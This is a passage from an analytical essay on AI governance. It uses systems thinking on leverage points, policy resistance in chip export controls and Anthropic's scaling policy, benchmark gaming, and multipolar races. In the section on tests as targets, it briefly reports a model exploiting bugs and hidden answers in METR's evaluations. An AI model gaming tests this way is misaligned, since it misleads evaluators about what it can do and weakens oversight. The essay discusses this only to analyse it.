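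"Too low" combines two claims. The first, that most measures act on weak points, could be tested by counting. Neither Nabavi and Browne nor s1m0n counted a defined set of measures, and the result would depend on how they grouped the points. s1m0n's scheme places openness about AI systems under feedback, its second-lowest level, while *Five Ps* places it in the pathway zone, its second-highest. Many new disclosure laws would therefore support the criticism under s1m0n's scheme but weaken it under the one in *Five Ps*.

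The criticism also describes legislation less well than it did in 2022, when Nabavi and Browne made it. Most of what they could review then was voluntary company programmes, and they noted that no strong and unified regulation existed. Since then, the EU has put the AI Act into force, Illinois and California have passed laws on audits, and Australia has accepted recommendations for new laws. These are changes to rules, information flows and balancing loops. The criticism still fits many companies' own programmes.

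The second claim, that measures at low leverage points achieve less, matters more and is an empirical question. The answer also depends on timing, because measures at high leverage points usually take longer. If capability doubles every four months, it will double 15 times during a change of mindset that takes five years. A compute limit that takes effect this year could do more to prevent a disaster next year than a better paradigm a decade from now, even if the paradigm would eventually have the larger effect.

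### Tests of the ranking

AI policy is too new for anyone to have tested Meadows's ranking of leverage points on it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that AI policymakers learn from climate policy and public health, which also deal with feedback loops and cascading failures. Sustainability researchers have used the ranking more than anyone else, so their field is the natural place to look for evidence.

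Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, argued that many sustainability measures target tangible but weak points. They condensed the list into four levels: parameters (points 12 to 10), feedbacks (9 to 7), design (6 to 4) and intent (3 to 1). They called the first two levels "shallow" and the last two "deep". They proposed a research agenda but did not test the order of the points. s1m0n later borrowed the four levels but drew the boundaries between them differently.

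Dorninger, Abson and colleagues reviewed the research on food and energy in a 2020 paper with the same main title. They searched two databases, found 1,906 articles, and kept the 301 that studied or proposed a specific measure. They classified each measure by level, and some counted towards more than one.

| Level | Share of classifications |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 41% |
| Feedbacks | 17% |
| Design | 37% |
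| Intent | 5% |

Dorninger and colleagues concluded that research neglects the deepest leverage points. The numbers support this conclusion about what researchers study, but they don't show which measures work. The share for design is also large in part because it includes many proposals for producing more knowledge, which count as changes to information flows. The review describes this as almost a natural bias, since scientists tend to recommend more research.

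One of the review's results complicates the ranking. Outcomes such as more efficient technology and lower emissions came largely from measures at the parameter level, while changes in norms came mostly from measures aimed at intent. Some of these outcomes were only proposed, so the result is weak evidence about effectiveness, but the best level may depend on the outcome someone wants. If a government mainly wants fewer dangerous incidents next year, deep change may not be the right measure of success.

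Local projects provide more direct evidence. In *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations*, Dabard, Mann and Martín-López (2025) studied 129 local projects in two UNESCO biosphere reserves, one north of Berlin and one south of Paris. They surveyed people from each project about its results and its plans to spread them. In the German reserve, for example, a village cultural association offered young people art workshops on their relationship with nature. Projects of this kind aimed at deep leverage points but had few ways to spread their effects. In the French reserve, a citizens' group pressed its town hall to buy sustainable supplies and create a permanent, independent commission on nature protection. These demands combined a shallow measure with a deep one, and projects of this kind had strong potential to transform the system.

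Dabard and colleagues concluded that shallow measures can't produce a transformation on their own but are necessary for one, because they produce visible results and give people a chance to learn and cooperate. But the study can't confirm that deep points are more powerful, because its score for transformative potential depended partly on whether a project acted on deep points. The study also relied on self-reported results and surveyed each project only once.

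*Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* similarly uses the four levels as a scale of "systemic depth" to rate other measures. Such studies apply the ranking without testing it.

Direct tests of whether the twelve leverage points are in the right order are hard to find. Product on Purpose's *Systems map / Leverage points*, an unsigned review, lists only one attempt, a 2014 study by Vodonick that followed three cohousing communities for two years. Three communities are too few to show whether the order is right.

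A proper test of the ranking would apply similar effort at different points in the same kind of system and compare the results by a measure that doesn't depend on the ranking. Meadows's best-known example meets only part of this standard. In a Dutch housing development, as s1m0n retells it, homes with the electricity meter in the front hall used 30 per cent less electricity than identical homes with the meter in the basement. This suggests that an information flow can have a large effect at little cost. But nobody compared moving the meter with raising the electricity price, so the example doesn't show that changing an information flow (point 6) has more effect than changing a number such as a price (point 12).

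*Structuring and advancing solution-oriented research for sustainability* proposes experiments and evaluations of completed measures to get better evidence of where leverage lies. AI regulators could gather such evidence by introducing audits and reporting deadlines at different times in different places and comparing how quickly companies find and correct faults.

### Objections and replies

The ranking rests mainly on Meadows's own judgement. Murphy notes that she supported it with argument, her long experience and comments from colleagues, and that later researchers regrouped her points without checking them. Her defenders can reply that she never claimed more. Nabavi and Browne deny that their zones form a fixed hierarchy, and s1m0n calls the list a tool for reflection. This is a good defence of the list as a set of questions, but it undermines the conclusion that AI policy intervenes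 too low on the list. If the order is only a prompt for thought, a measure's place in it cannot show that the measure is weak.

Some defenders give a reason for the order. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the United Nations' development goals, describes the levels as nested. A system's goals shape its institutions, the institutions determine its feedback, and the feedback determines which numbers people can or should change. For example, *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* argues that protecting more land is crucial, but that how much a society will protect depends on whether it respects nature or wants to exploit it. In AI, a government that sees its main task as winning a race is unlikely to set a strict compute limit. High points can therefore constrain low ones, though influence also runs upwards, since a serious incident or a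 successful limit could change what a government wants.

A large enough change in a number can also transform a system's behaviour. In the earlier example of a regulator whose information was 12 months old, raising the monthly correction from 10 to 15 per cent makes the swings grow without end instead of settling.

Fines could have a similar effect. The AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, €15 million is less than three hours' revenue, while 3 per cent is €1.5 billion. The company might treat the smaller fine as a cost of business but reorganize itself to avoid the larger one.

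Meadows anticipated this objection. She wrote that numbers become leverage points when they reach a range that sets off something higher on the list, as interest rates do when they change the strength of a reinforcing loop. Her reply fits both examples, but it makes the ranking hard to refute, because any change in a number that has a large effect counts as a change at a higher point.

Goals and paradigms are hard to act on. Murphy finds Meadows's account of the top leverage points almost spiritual and complains that it does not explain how to reach them. s1m0n concedes that nobody can legislate a new worldview overnight, but replies that paradigms do change, as they did with slavery. He adds that the chemical weapons ban shows humanity can decline to use a technology. But that ban works through a treaty and inspections, which are rules and balancing loops. A change of attitude may have made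 the treaty possible, but states needed these lower leverage points to put it into practice.

Goals are easier to change on a small scale. The designers of Polis chose a different goal for one platform, and an AI company can decide which results earn its staff a bonus. Changing the goal of a whole industry or country is much harder, since the first company or country to change may fall behind its competitors.

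*Stop Using Leverage Points* objects to the metaphor. A lever suggests that someone outside the system can force it to move, but in a system of feedback loops, the effects of every push come back to whoever made it. The article describes a development agency that commissioned detailed maps of feedback loops in an African country and identified leverage points on them. The agency then planned its projects by turning pieces of the maps into straight chains of cause and effect, which left out the feedback the maps were meant to show. Anyone who assigns an AI law to a single leverage point risks the same mistake. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) therefore recommends several kinds of AI measures at once, with continuous checks on whether companies, governments and AI systems are adapting around them.

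Leverage points are also hard to find. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* notes that researchers have no widely accepted method for finding them without a quantitative model. Covarrubias (2024), in *Systemic Perspective, Leverage Points and Artificial Intelligence*, hopes that AI itself could help by analysing social data and simulating policies, but all his examples are hypothetical.

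Leverage also depends on who is acting. Murphy compares a policymaker, who can change rules fairly easily, with a student activist, who can't. For the activist, a weaker point within reach may be more useful than the strongest point in the system. Murphy adds that leverage points have leverage points of their own, so the activist might look for ways to influence the policymaker. In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI's security team nor the staff of Services Australia could have rewritten liability law or changed the aims of the AI industry. But OpenAI could have sent its warning 29 days earlier, and Services Australia could have had someone check the inbox every morning.

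## Policy resistance in AI governance

A measure can act on a strong leverage point and still achieve little if the people it affects work to restore what they had before. This is policy resistance, which *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001) describes as a system's response defeating an attempt to change it. In one of the paper's examples, smokers of low-tar cigarettes get less nicotine from each cigarette, so they smoke more of them and inhale for longer, and end up taking in more carcinogens than before.

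### How other actors offset a policy

Thirty years earlier, Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, claimed that social systems are insensitive to most of the changes policymakers choose. In his model of a city, subsidized housing backfires because it attracts people with low incomes until they far outnumber the available jobs. Living standards then fall until newcomers stop arriving. He also simulated job creation, training and federal aid, and found that all four programmes ranged from ineffective to harmful in the model.

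In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), Donella Meadows traced policy resistance to conflicting goals. Several actors try to move the same stock, such as the supply of illegal drugs, towards different levels. Suppose the police pull supply towards 0 and dealers pull it towards 100. If they pull equally hard, supply settles at 50. If the police double their effort, it falls to 33. If the dealers then double theirs, it returns to 50, with both sides working twice as hard as before.

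Resistance can also be partial. If the dealers increase their effort by only half, supply settles at 43, so they have offset 57 per cent of the reduction. Energy economists measure a similar share, the rebound effect, when people use more energy because using it has become cheaper.

Meadows's starkest case is Romania, which banned abortion for women under 45 in the late 1960s to raise its birth rate. She writes that the rate soon tripled, though annual statistics show it roughly doubling. But couples still wanted small families, and contraceptives were illegal too, so many women had dangerous illegal abortions. The birth rate slowly fell almost to its earlier level, while the maternal death rate tripled. Hungary was also worried about its low birth rate, but it found that cramped housing was one reason for small families and rewarded larger families with more space. Meadows writes that this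 policy worked much better than Romania's, but only partly, because housing was not the only reason.

### Export controls on chips

Some policies reduce a problem through a balancing loop but also set off a slower chain of side effects that brings it back. In another of Sterman's examples, putting out every small forest fire lets dead wood accumulate, which makes later fires larger.

Not every harmful side effect fits this pattern. Wells in South East Asia that were meant to prevent diarrhoea exposed people to arsenic. *The application of system dynamics modelling to environmental health decision-making and policy* classifies this as policy resistance, but the arsenic was a new problem and did not bring the diarrhoea back.

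In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Two side effects could offset the controls. Developers who can't buy more chips have a stronger reason to use each one efficiently, and Chinese chip makers gain customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, the leading American designer. If these effects are strong, Chinese AI should fall behind at first and then catch up, and Chinese developers should improve their efficiency faster than American ones.

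The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to confirm this in December 2024. It reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, with a final run that cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. The model rivalled leading American ones. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers adapted to the controls by designing the model and its software around this weakness.

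But efficiency was improving anyway. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. V3 came out 21 months after OpenAI's GPT-4, so at that rate it would have needed about a sixth of the computing power to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's published figures imply that V3 used about a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so it was ahead of the trend, but Epoch's range of five to 14 months for the halving time is too wide to show that the controls were the reason.

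Efficiency gains offset the controls only to the extent that rivals don't make the same gains. Suppose the controls cut a developer's chip supply by 75 per cent, and the scarcity leads it to double the effective computing power it gets from each chip. Its total effective computing power is then down by only half, so it has offset a third of the cut. But if American developers adopt the same methods, its disadvantage relative to them is still 75 per cent. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could use them too.

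There is also evidence that the export controls constrained Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of the controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Kessler had an interest in showing that the policy worked, but Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effect.

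The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. This smuggling weakened the export controls, but it is also evidence that they made chips harder to buy legally, since buyers would otherwise have had no reason to pay smugglers.

The evidence therefore supports a partial offset of unknown size, but it doesn't show that the controls helped Chinese AI overall. The United States also kept changing the policy, so no version had long to take effect. It tightened the rules in October 2023, restricted another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, and agreed three months later to license its sale.

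### Laboratories founded for safety

In *escalation*, each rival sets its goal slightly above what the other has achieved. Each acts only to reach its own goal, but their actions together form a reinforcing loop. If two rivals take turns moving 10 per cent ahead of each other, both grow by 21 per cent each round.

Critics of safety-minded AI companies describe a feedback loop. People who fear that a careless developer will build powerful AI first found a company to do it more carefully. The new company has to build leading models to have any influence. Its progress pressures other developers, which gives the next group of worried people a reason to found another company.

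The order in which several AI labs were founded fits this account. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015, partly because they worried about the lead Google had after buying the AI company DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees, some of whom had concerns about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

The loop also predicts that rivals will release models sooner because of these companies. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did partly because of rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back, and did not release Claude until March 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the pressure on OpenAI, because the rumours were enough to create it.

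A race might well have started without any of the founders. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had commercial reasons to develop it. The founders may have brought the race forward by some years or hardly at all, and there is no way to test which.

Escalation can also raise safety standards. Meadows noted that competition towards a desirable goal can speed everyone's progress. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It claims that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules from September 2023, led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months (Anthropic, 2026). According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have now done so. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked companies to publish theirs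 before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably influenced the content of other companies' policies more than their decision to write them.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

When performance falls short of a standard, people can improve the performance or lower the standard. Meadows called the second course *drift to low performance*. A lower standard leaves a smaller gap, so people make less effort, performance falls further and they lower the standard again. Each reduction is usually small, and people excuse it by pointing out that everybody else is having trouble too.

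Anthropic's original policy committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, and to pausing development if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pause pledge. It also turned some of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model.

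Earlier changes look like drift too. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that version 2.0 extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the loss of that promise, and a company spokesperson replied that changes go through a defined process that ends with the board. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards, version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders those safeguards had to stop. But versions 2.0 and 2.1 also made the policy stricter in some ways, as each added new capability thresholds.

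The drift account predicts that performance falls along with the standard, but Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic instead weakened a promise about future models.

Anthropic's own explanation is closer to escalation. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and thresholds that proved hard to measure. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that is not enough to show that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available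 before the trials end.

Another explanation is that the pledge was never very firm. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, but they add that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's account recalled employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

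Dropping the pledge may have removed a reason to distort the evidence. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund concluded that openly admitting the constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow. The blogger Zvi was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but also preferred an open withdrawal to a silent breach later.

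Version 3.0 contains the structure that produces drift and some protection against it. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if the company has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Its strictest standards therefore depend on what its competitors do. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better and costs no more, and to avoid lowering its published safety goals merely because it has missed them. Meadows similarly recommended basing standards on the best performance instead of the worst.

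Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training anyway. A company's written standard and its conduct can change in different ways, so a test for drift has to measure both.

### Tests as targets

*Rule beating* means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. In the 1970s Vermont required a complex approval process for developments with lots of ten acres or less, and Meadows reports that the state now has an extraordinary number of lots just over ten acres. Nvidia responded similarly to the first export controls, which covered chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The company reduced the transfer rate of its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800.

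The loop continues when the authorities tighten the rule and people look for the next gap. If AI evaluations follow this pattern, scores will rise faster than the ability the test is meant to measure, and part of the gain will disappear when evaluators change the test.

Both developers and models have produced such gaps. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking based on users' votes. That version came second, but the one Meta released came 32nd. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and hidden answers in METR's tests.

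These two cases may need different remedies. Meadows distinguished rule beating from *seeking the wrong goal*, in which people faithfully pursue a badly chosen measure. In India, for example, a family planning programme set targets for the number of contraceptive devices fitted, and doctors fitted some without the women's consent. Meta's staff presumably knew that users of the ranking wanted to compare released models, which would make their case rule beating. A model rewarded in training for passing tests may instead be pursuing exactly the goal its developers gave it. If so, better rewards in training would help more than stricter rules for tests.

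Optimizing for a test is a real problem, but it does not explain every high score. Test questions often end up in training data by accident, which can make scores overstate ability, and high scores can also be genuine. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match those in a popular test. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well as on the original test.

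### Explaining failure after the fact

The main objection to the idea of policy resistance is that almost any disappointing policy can be called resisted afterwards. Sterman's own examples illustrate the problem. For cigarettes, Sterman describes a mechanism that researchers can check by measuring how people smoke. But the health care example is only that the United States spends more than any other country and has worse results than most developed countries, with no intervention or response identified. Such lists also leave out successes, such as the vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox.

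The reaction to Anthropic's new policy included a small example of the same problem. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked for credit for having called the policy empty. A commenter was willing to give him credit but first asked where he had said so in advance.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends judging AI policies by their effects on markets, decisions and the distribution of risk as well as by compliance. This would help expose rule beating, because a policy can fail to achieve its purpose even when compliance looks perfect. But the more outcomes people examine afterwards, the more likely they are to find one that got worse for unrelated reasons.

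To make the diagnosis testable, analysts would have to identify the offsetting loop before the policy starts, including who will respond, by what means and how soon. They would also have to estimate how much of the policy's direct effect the response will cancel, and say which result would prove them wrong. The table gives possible tests for the four AI cases.

| Predicted response | What to measure | Evidence against it |
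|---|---|---|
| Chip shortages make Chinese developers more efficient | Computing power needed for the same performance, in China and elsewhere | Both groups improve at the same rate |
| A new safety-minded company speeds up its rivals | Rivals' release dates and time spent on safety tests, before and after it enters | No change, or a change that began earlier |
| Anthropic lowers safety goals that it misses | Published goals that it met, missed or lowered | Missed goals stay in place |
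| Developers optimize for a test | Scores on the public test and on new questions of equal difficulty | The gap doesn't grow |

The third test is the easiest to run, because Anthropic has promised to keep its old goals online and revises its rules often enough to provide data. It listed three further versions of the policy in April and May 2026. The second test is the hardest, because new companies are rare and many other things change when one appears.

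Confirming that resistance offsets part of a policy's effect doesn't settle whether to keep the policy. Meadows advised governments to consider giving up policies that meet strong resistance, as the United States did when it ended Prohibition in 1933, and to look for goals that everyone can share. That makes sense when a policy achieves too little to justify the struggle. But a government might reasonably decide that an export control is worth keeping even if it loses a third of its effect.

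## Multipolar traps and the metacrisis

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. If every company reasons this way, none stops, even if they would all prefer a slower race. This is a *multipolar trap*, in which each competitor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if they all do it. Some writers believe that such traps drive most of the world's large risks, and they call the result the *metacrisis*.

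### From the prisoner's dilemma to Moloch

The simplest multipolar trap is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which game theorists devised in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, both serve longer than if both had kept silent.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied the idea to whole societies in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The title refers to a god who stands for the cruelty of modern civilization in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists arms races, education and government corruption among Alexander's examples. In the most competitive cases, one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something that everyone values. The others must then make the same sacrifice or drop out, and the advantage disappears.

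Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical reply, retells Alexander's example of a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farmers install one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, profits return to zero.

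### A race in numbers

Suppose two AI developers decide in every round whether to show restraint or to race.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a single round, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced.

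If the game continues, each developer can punish the other later. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value today of one point in the next round. It is less than 1 if the developers are impatient or think the game might end. Suppose each of them shows restraint until the other races, and from then on always races. As long as both keep to this, each earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A developer that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3. Even quite impatient rivals can therefore keep an agreement, as long as each immediately sees what the other has done.

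Late detection makes cheating more attractive. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheater gets 4 in each, and the condition for cooperation becomes 3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1/3. For k = 4, the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.76.

| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most unseen rounds that restraint can survive | 1 | 4 | 10 | 21 |

A developer's discount factor depends partly on how soon it expects the AI race to end. Suppose a round lasts a month and a developer sees a 20 per cent chance each month that the race will end, after which no one can punish cheating. Its discount factor is then at most 0.8, so restraint can last only if cheating is detected within four months. If the developer sees a 5 per cent chance, the limit is 21 months. An agreement can therefore collapse because developers believe the race is nearly over, even if inspectors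 detect cheating as quickly as before.

A larger prize for racing alone also raises the minimum discount factor. If a lone racer gets 5 points instead of 4, the minimum rises from 1/3 to 1/2 with immediate detection, and from 0.76 to 0.84 with a delay of four rounds.

Repeated play makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping first. The threat of punishment deters a developer only while its rival can still catch up, so it wouldn't deter one whose secret lead became permanent.

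### How common are the traps?

Nintil objects that one-off dilemmas are rare and that people often solve the repeated ones through norms, contracts and concern for one another. When demand for cathode-ray tubes fell, for example, manufacturers formed a cartel to cut production in an orderly way. In 2000 the payment companies PayPal and X.com, whose staff had been exhausting themselves to beat each other, merged before a market crash could ruin both.

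These examples weaken the claim that competition always destroys whatever people value, but they are an awkward model for AI. Competition law generally forbids cartels because they harm customers, so AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might need a government's permission.

Alexander later qualified his own account in Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020), which argues that evolution works best with some competition, but not total competition. Without competition, a species would never evolve eyes, but competition that is too fierce can also prevent a fitter animal from evolving. Something similar may hold for AI companies. A company with no rivals has little reason to improve its products, while one fighting to survive may cut any research whose benefits come late, including safety research.

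### From polycrisis to metacrisis

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that make one another worse. The French philosopher Edgar Morin used the word in the 1990s, and the historian Adam Tooze popularized it in 2022. That year Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised food and energy prices in countries that the pandemic had already left in debt. The war and the pandemic had different origins, but together they did more damage than either would have done alone.

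The metacrisis thesis adds that the world's separate catastrophic risks share underlying causes, so people cannot solve them one by one. In a polycrisis, a country might build up food reserves or reduce its debt so that one crisis doesn't set off the next, but in a metacrisis these measures would help only until the shared causes produced another danger.

The thesis's best-known advocate is Daniel Schmachtenberger. The Great Simplification introduces him as a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public debate. He applied the thesis to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a long conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens.

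Schmachtenberger argues that people are better at achieving goals than at choosing good ones. Their goals typically concern a limited group, a short period and a few measurable results. He imagines a United Nations body whose budget depends on how many hungry people it feeds. It can raise that number with fertilizers and pesticides that damage soil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. The officials need not be malicious to do this, because they would lose their funding if they put the soil first.

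Rivalry makes narrow goals hard to give up. In one of Schmachtenberger's thought experiments, some early peoples refuse the plough because they would have to castrate and whip the animals that pull it. Their neighbours adopt it, harvest more, grow in number and eventually defeat them. He argues that once a technology gives a competitive advantage, rivals have to use it or something comparable.

In Schmachtenberger's account, markets also favor companies that play down the risks of their products. Such a company reaches customers first and uses its early revenue to lobby against regulation. A company that studies the risks carefully spends time and money, and may conclude that it shouldn't build the product, which leaves it with no revenue and little influence. Limited liability strengthens this bias because decision-makers share in the profits but rarely pay for the harm.

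People have ruined their surroundings for thousands of years, but until the industrial age they could ruin only a region. Nuclear weapons were the first technology that could destroy almost everything quickly, and engineered organisms and AI may be able to do the same. Schmachtenberger concludes that the causes now "overdetermine failure". Preventing a disaster with AI would not prevent one with synthetic biology, and dealing with individual risks would "only buy a tiny bit of time".

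Hagens traced the problem to an economy that has to grow. Schmachtenberger thinks this growth itself results from rivalry. When one actor builds up a surplus for its own security, its rivals become less secure and build up theirs, so the total grows even though nobody intended it. In system dynamics this is called escalation, the reinforcing loop that also drives arms races.

### AI as an accelerant

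In this argument, AI is one of the dangers and also makes the others worse. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help its owner design a virus or a drone. It can also help with propaganda, finance and the design of better AI chips. Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni-use", in contrast to *dual-use* technologies, which have both civilian and military applications.

He gives the example of software that searches for new medicines and can also search for chemical weapons. Developers build it to help patients, but they also make chemical weapons easier to find. In the game, AI increases what a lone racer can win and adds players who previously lacked the skill to take part.

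The argument leaves out defenders, who can use the same tools. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker exploit them, but it can also help a company fix them first. Whether AI makes the other risks worse on balance therefore has to be assessed separately for each one. In biology the attacker may have the advantage, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than releasing a virus.

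AI development is itself a multipolar trap. Schmachtenberger's examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, safety-minded companies that joined the race. He thinks the way out is for competitors to reach an agreement, but only if each can tell whether the others are keeping it.

### The third attractor

In system dynamics, an *attractor* is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. Schmachtenberger has argued in talks that powerful, widely available technology pulls the world towards two of them. One is catastrophe, because many actors can do great harm and nobody stops them all. The other is centralized control, because a government would need to watch everybody to stop them all. He calls a future that avoids both the *third attractor*.

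Alexander had described the same dilemma. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* quotes him on the choice between "discoordination and tyranny". He called it a really hard problem because a society with one all-powerful coordinator risks a Stalin, while one without any central authority stays stuck in every multipolar trap. Schmachtenberger hopes for institutions that people would willingly support and that could coordinate millions of them without a ruler.

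*Civilizational design* is the deliberate construction of such institutions. Much of what Schmachtenberger says about it is abstract, such as his call for a civilization in which wisdom directs intelligence. But some of his proposals are specific enough to discuss:

- Prices would include the cost of replacing what a producer takes from nature and of cleaning up its pollution.
- Developers would investigate the indirect effects of a technology before releasing it, and could no longer excuse harm by saying that nobody can foresee everything.
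- Social media companies would give up advertising as their source of income and measure success by users' psychological development and their ties across political divides.

The Consilience Project's paper *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022) gives the reasoning behind the last two. It argues that tools change the habits and values of the people who use them, so designers should consider those effects from the start, an approach it calls *axiological design*.

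Each of these proposals is subject to the trap it is meant to solve. Schmachtenberger admits that a company paying the full cost of its copper would price itself out of the market unless all its competitors had to pay too. His model for a solution is the Sabbath, where a law that binds everybody to rest removes the advantage of working an extra day. Without that law, somebody who works seven days instead of six does a sixth more work and gets ahead, and others follow until everyone is level again and nobody rests.

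A religious community or a state can enforce such a law, but no world government exists to enforce one between countries. The third attractor therefore depends largely on whether rivals can make and keep agreements without a common ruler, and rivals have long tried to do so.

### Treaties and commons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Many others could have built them but relied on allies, accepted inspections or decided the weapons weren't worth having. So competition doesn't always force countries to adopt a powerful technology in the way Schmachtenberger says it forced societies to adopt the plough.

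Arms treaties also support the part of the game about detection. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases and kept watch outside missile factories, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in four years. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from 2008, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

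The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted only in 1992. Two treaties are too few to prove that inspections make the difference, but the cheating happened under the treaty that lacked them.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty also changed the payoffs, because members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside it and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began to rise after 2012, but scientists did not report this until 2018. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. In the game, restraint survives six rounds of undetected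 cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.83. That is plausible for a chemical with affordable substitutes, but companies that give up a lead in AI have no comparable substitute.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied smaller groups in *Governing the Commons* (1990). About a hundred fishermen at Alanya, in Turkey, had fought over the best fishing places until they agreed to draw lots for starting places each September. Each fisherman then moved to the next place every day, so all got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took a good place out of turn would meet the fisherman assigned to it, so cheating was discovered the same morning. Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements of this kind usually had clear boundaries, monitoring by the users themselves and penalties that began small, but she also described groups that failed.

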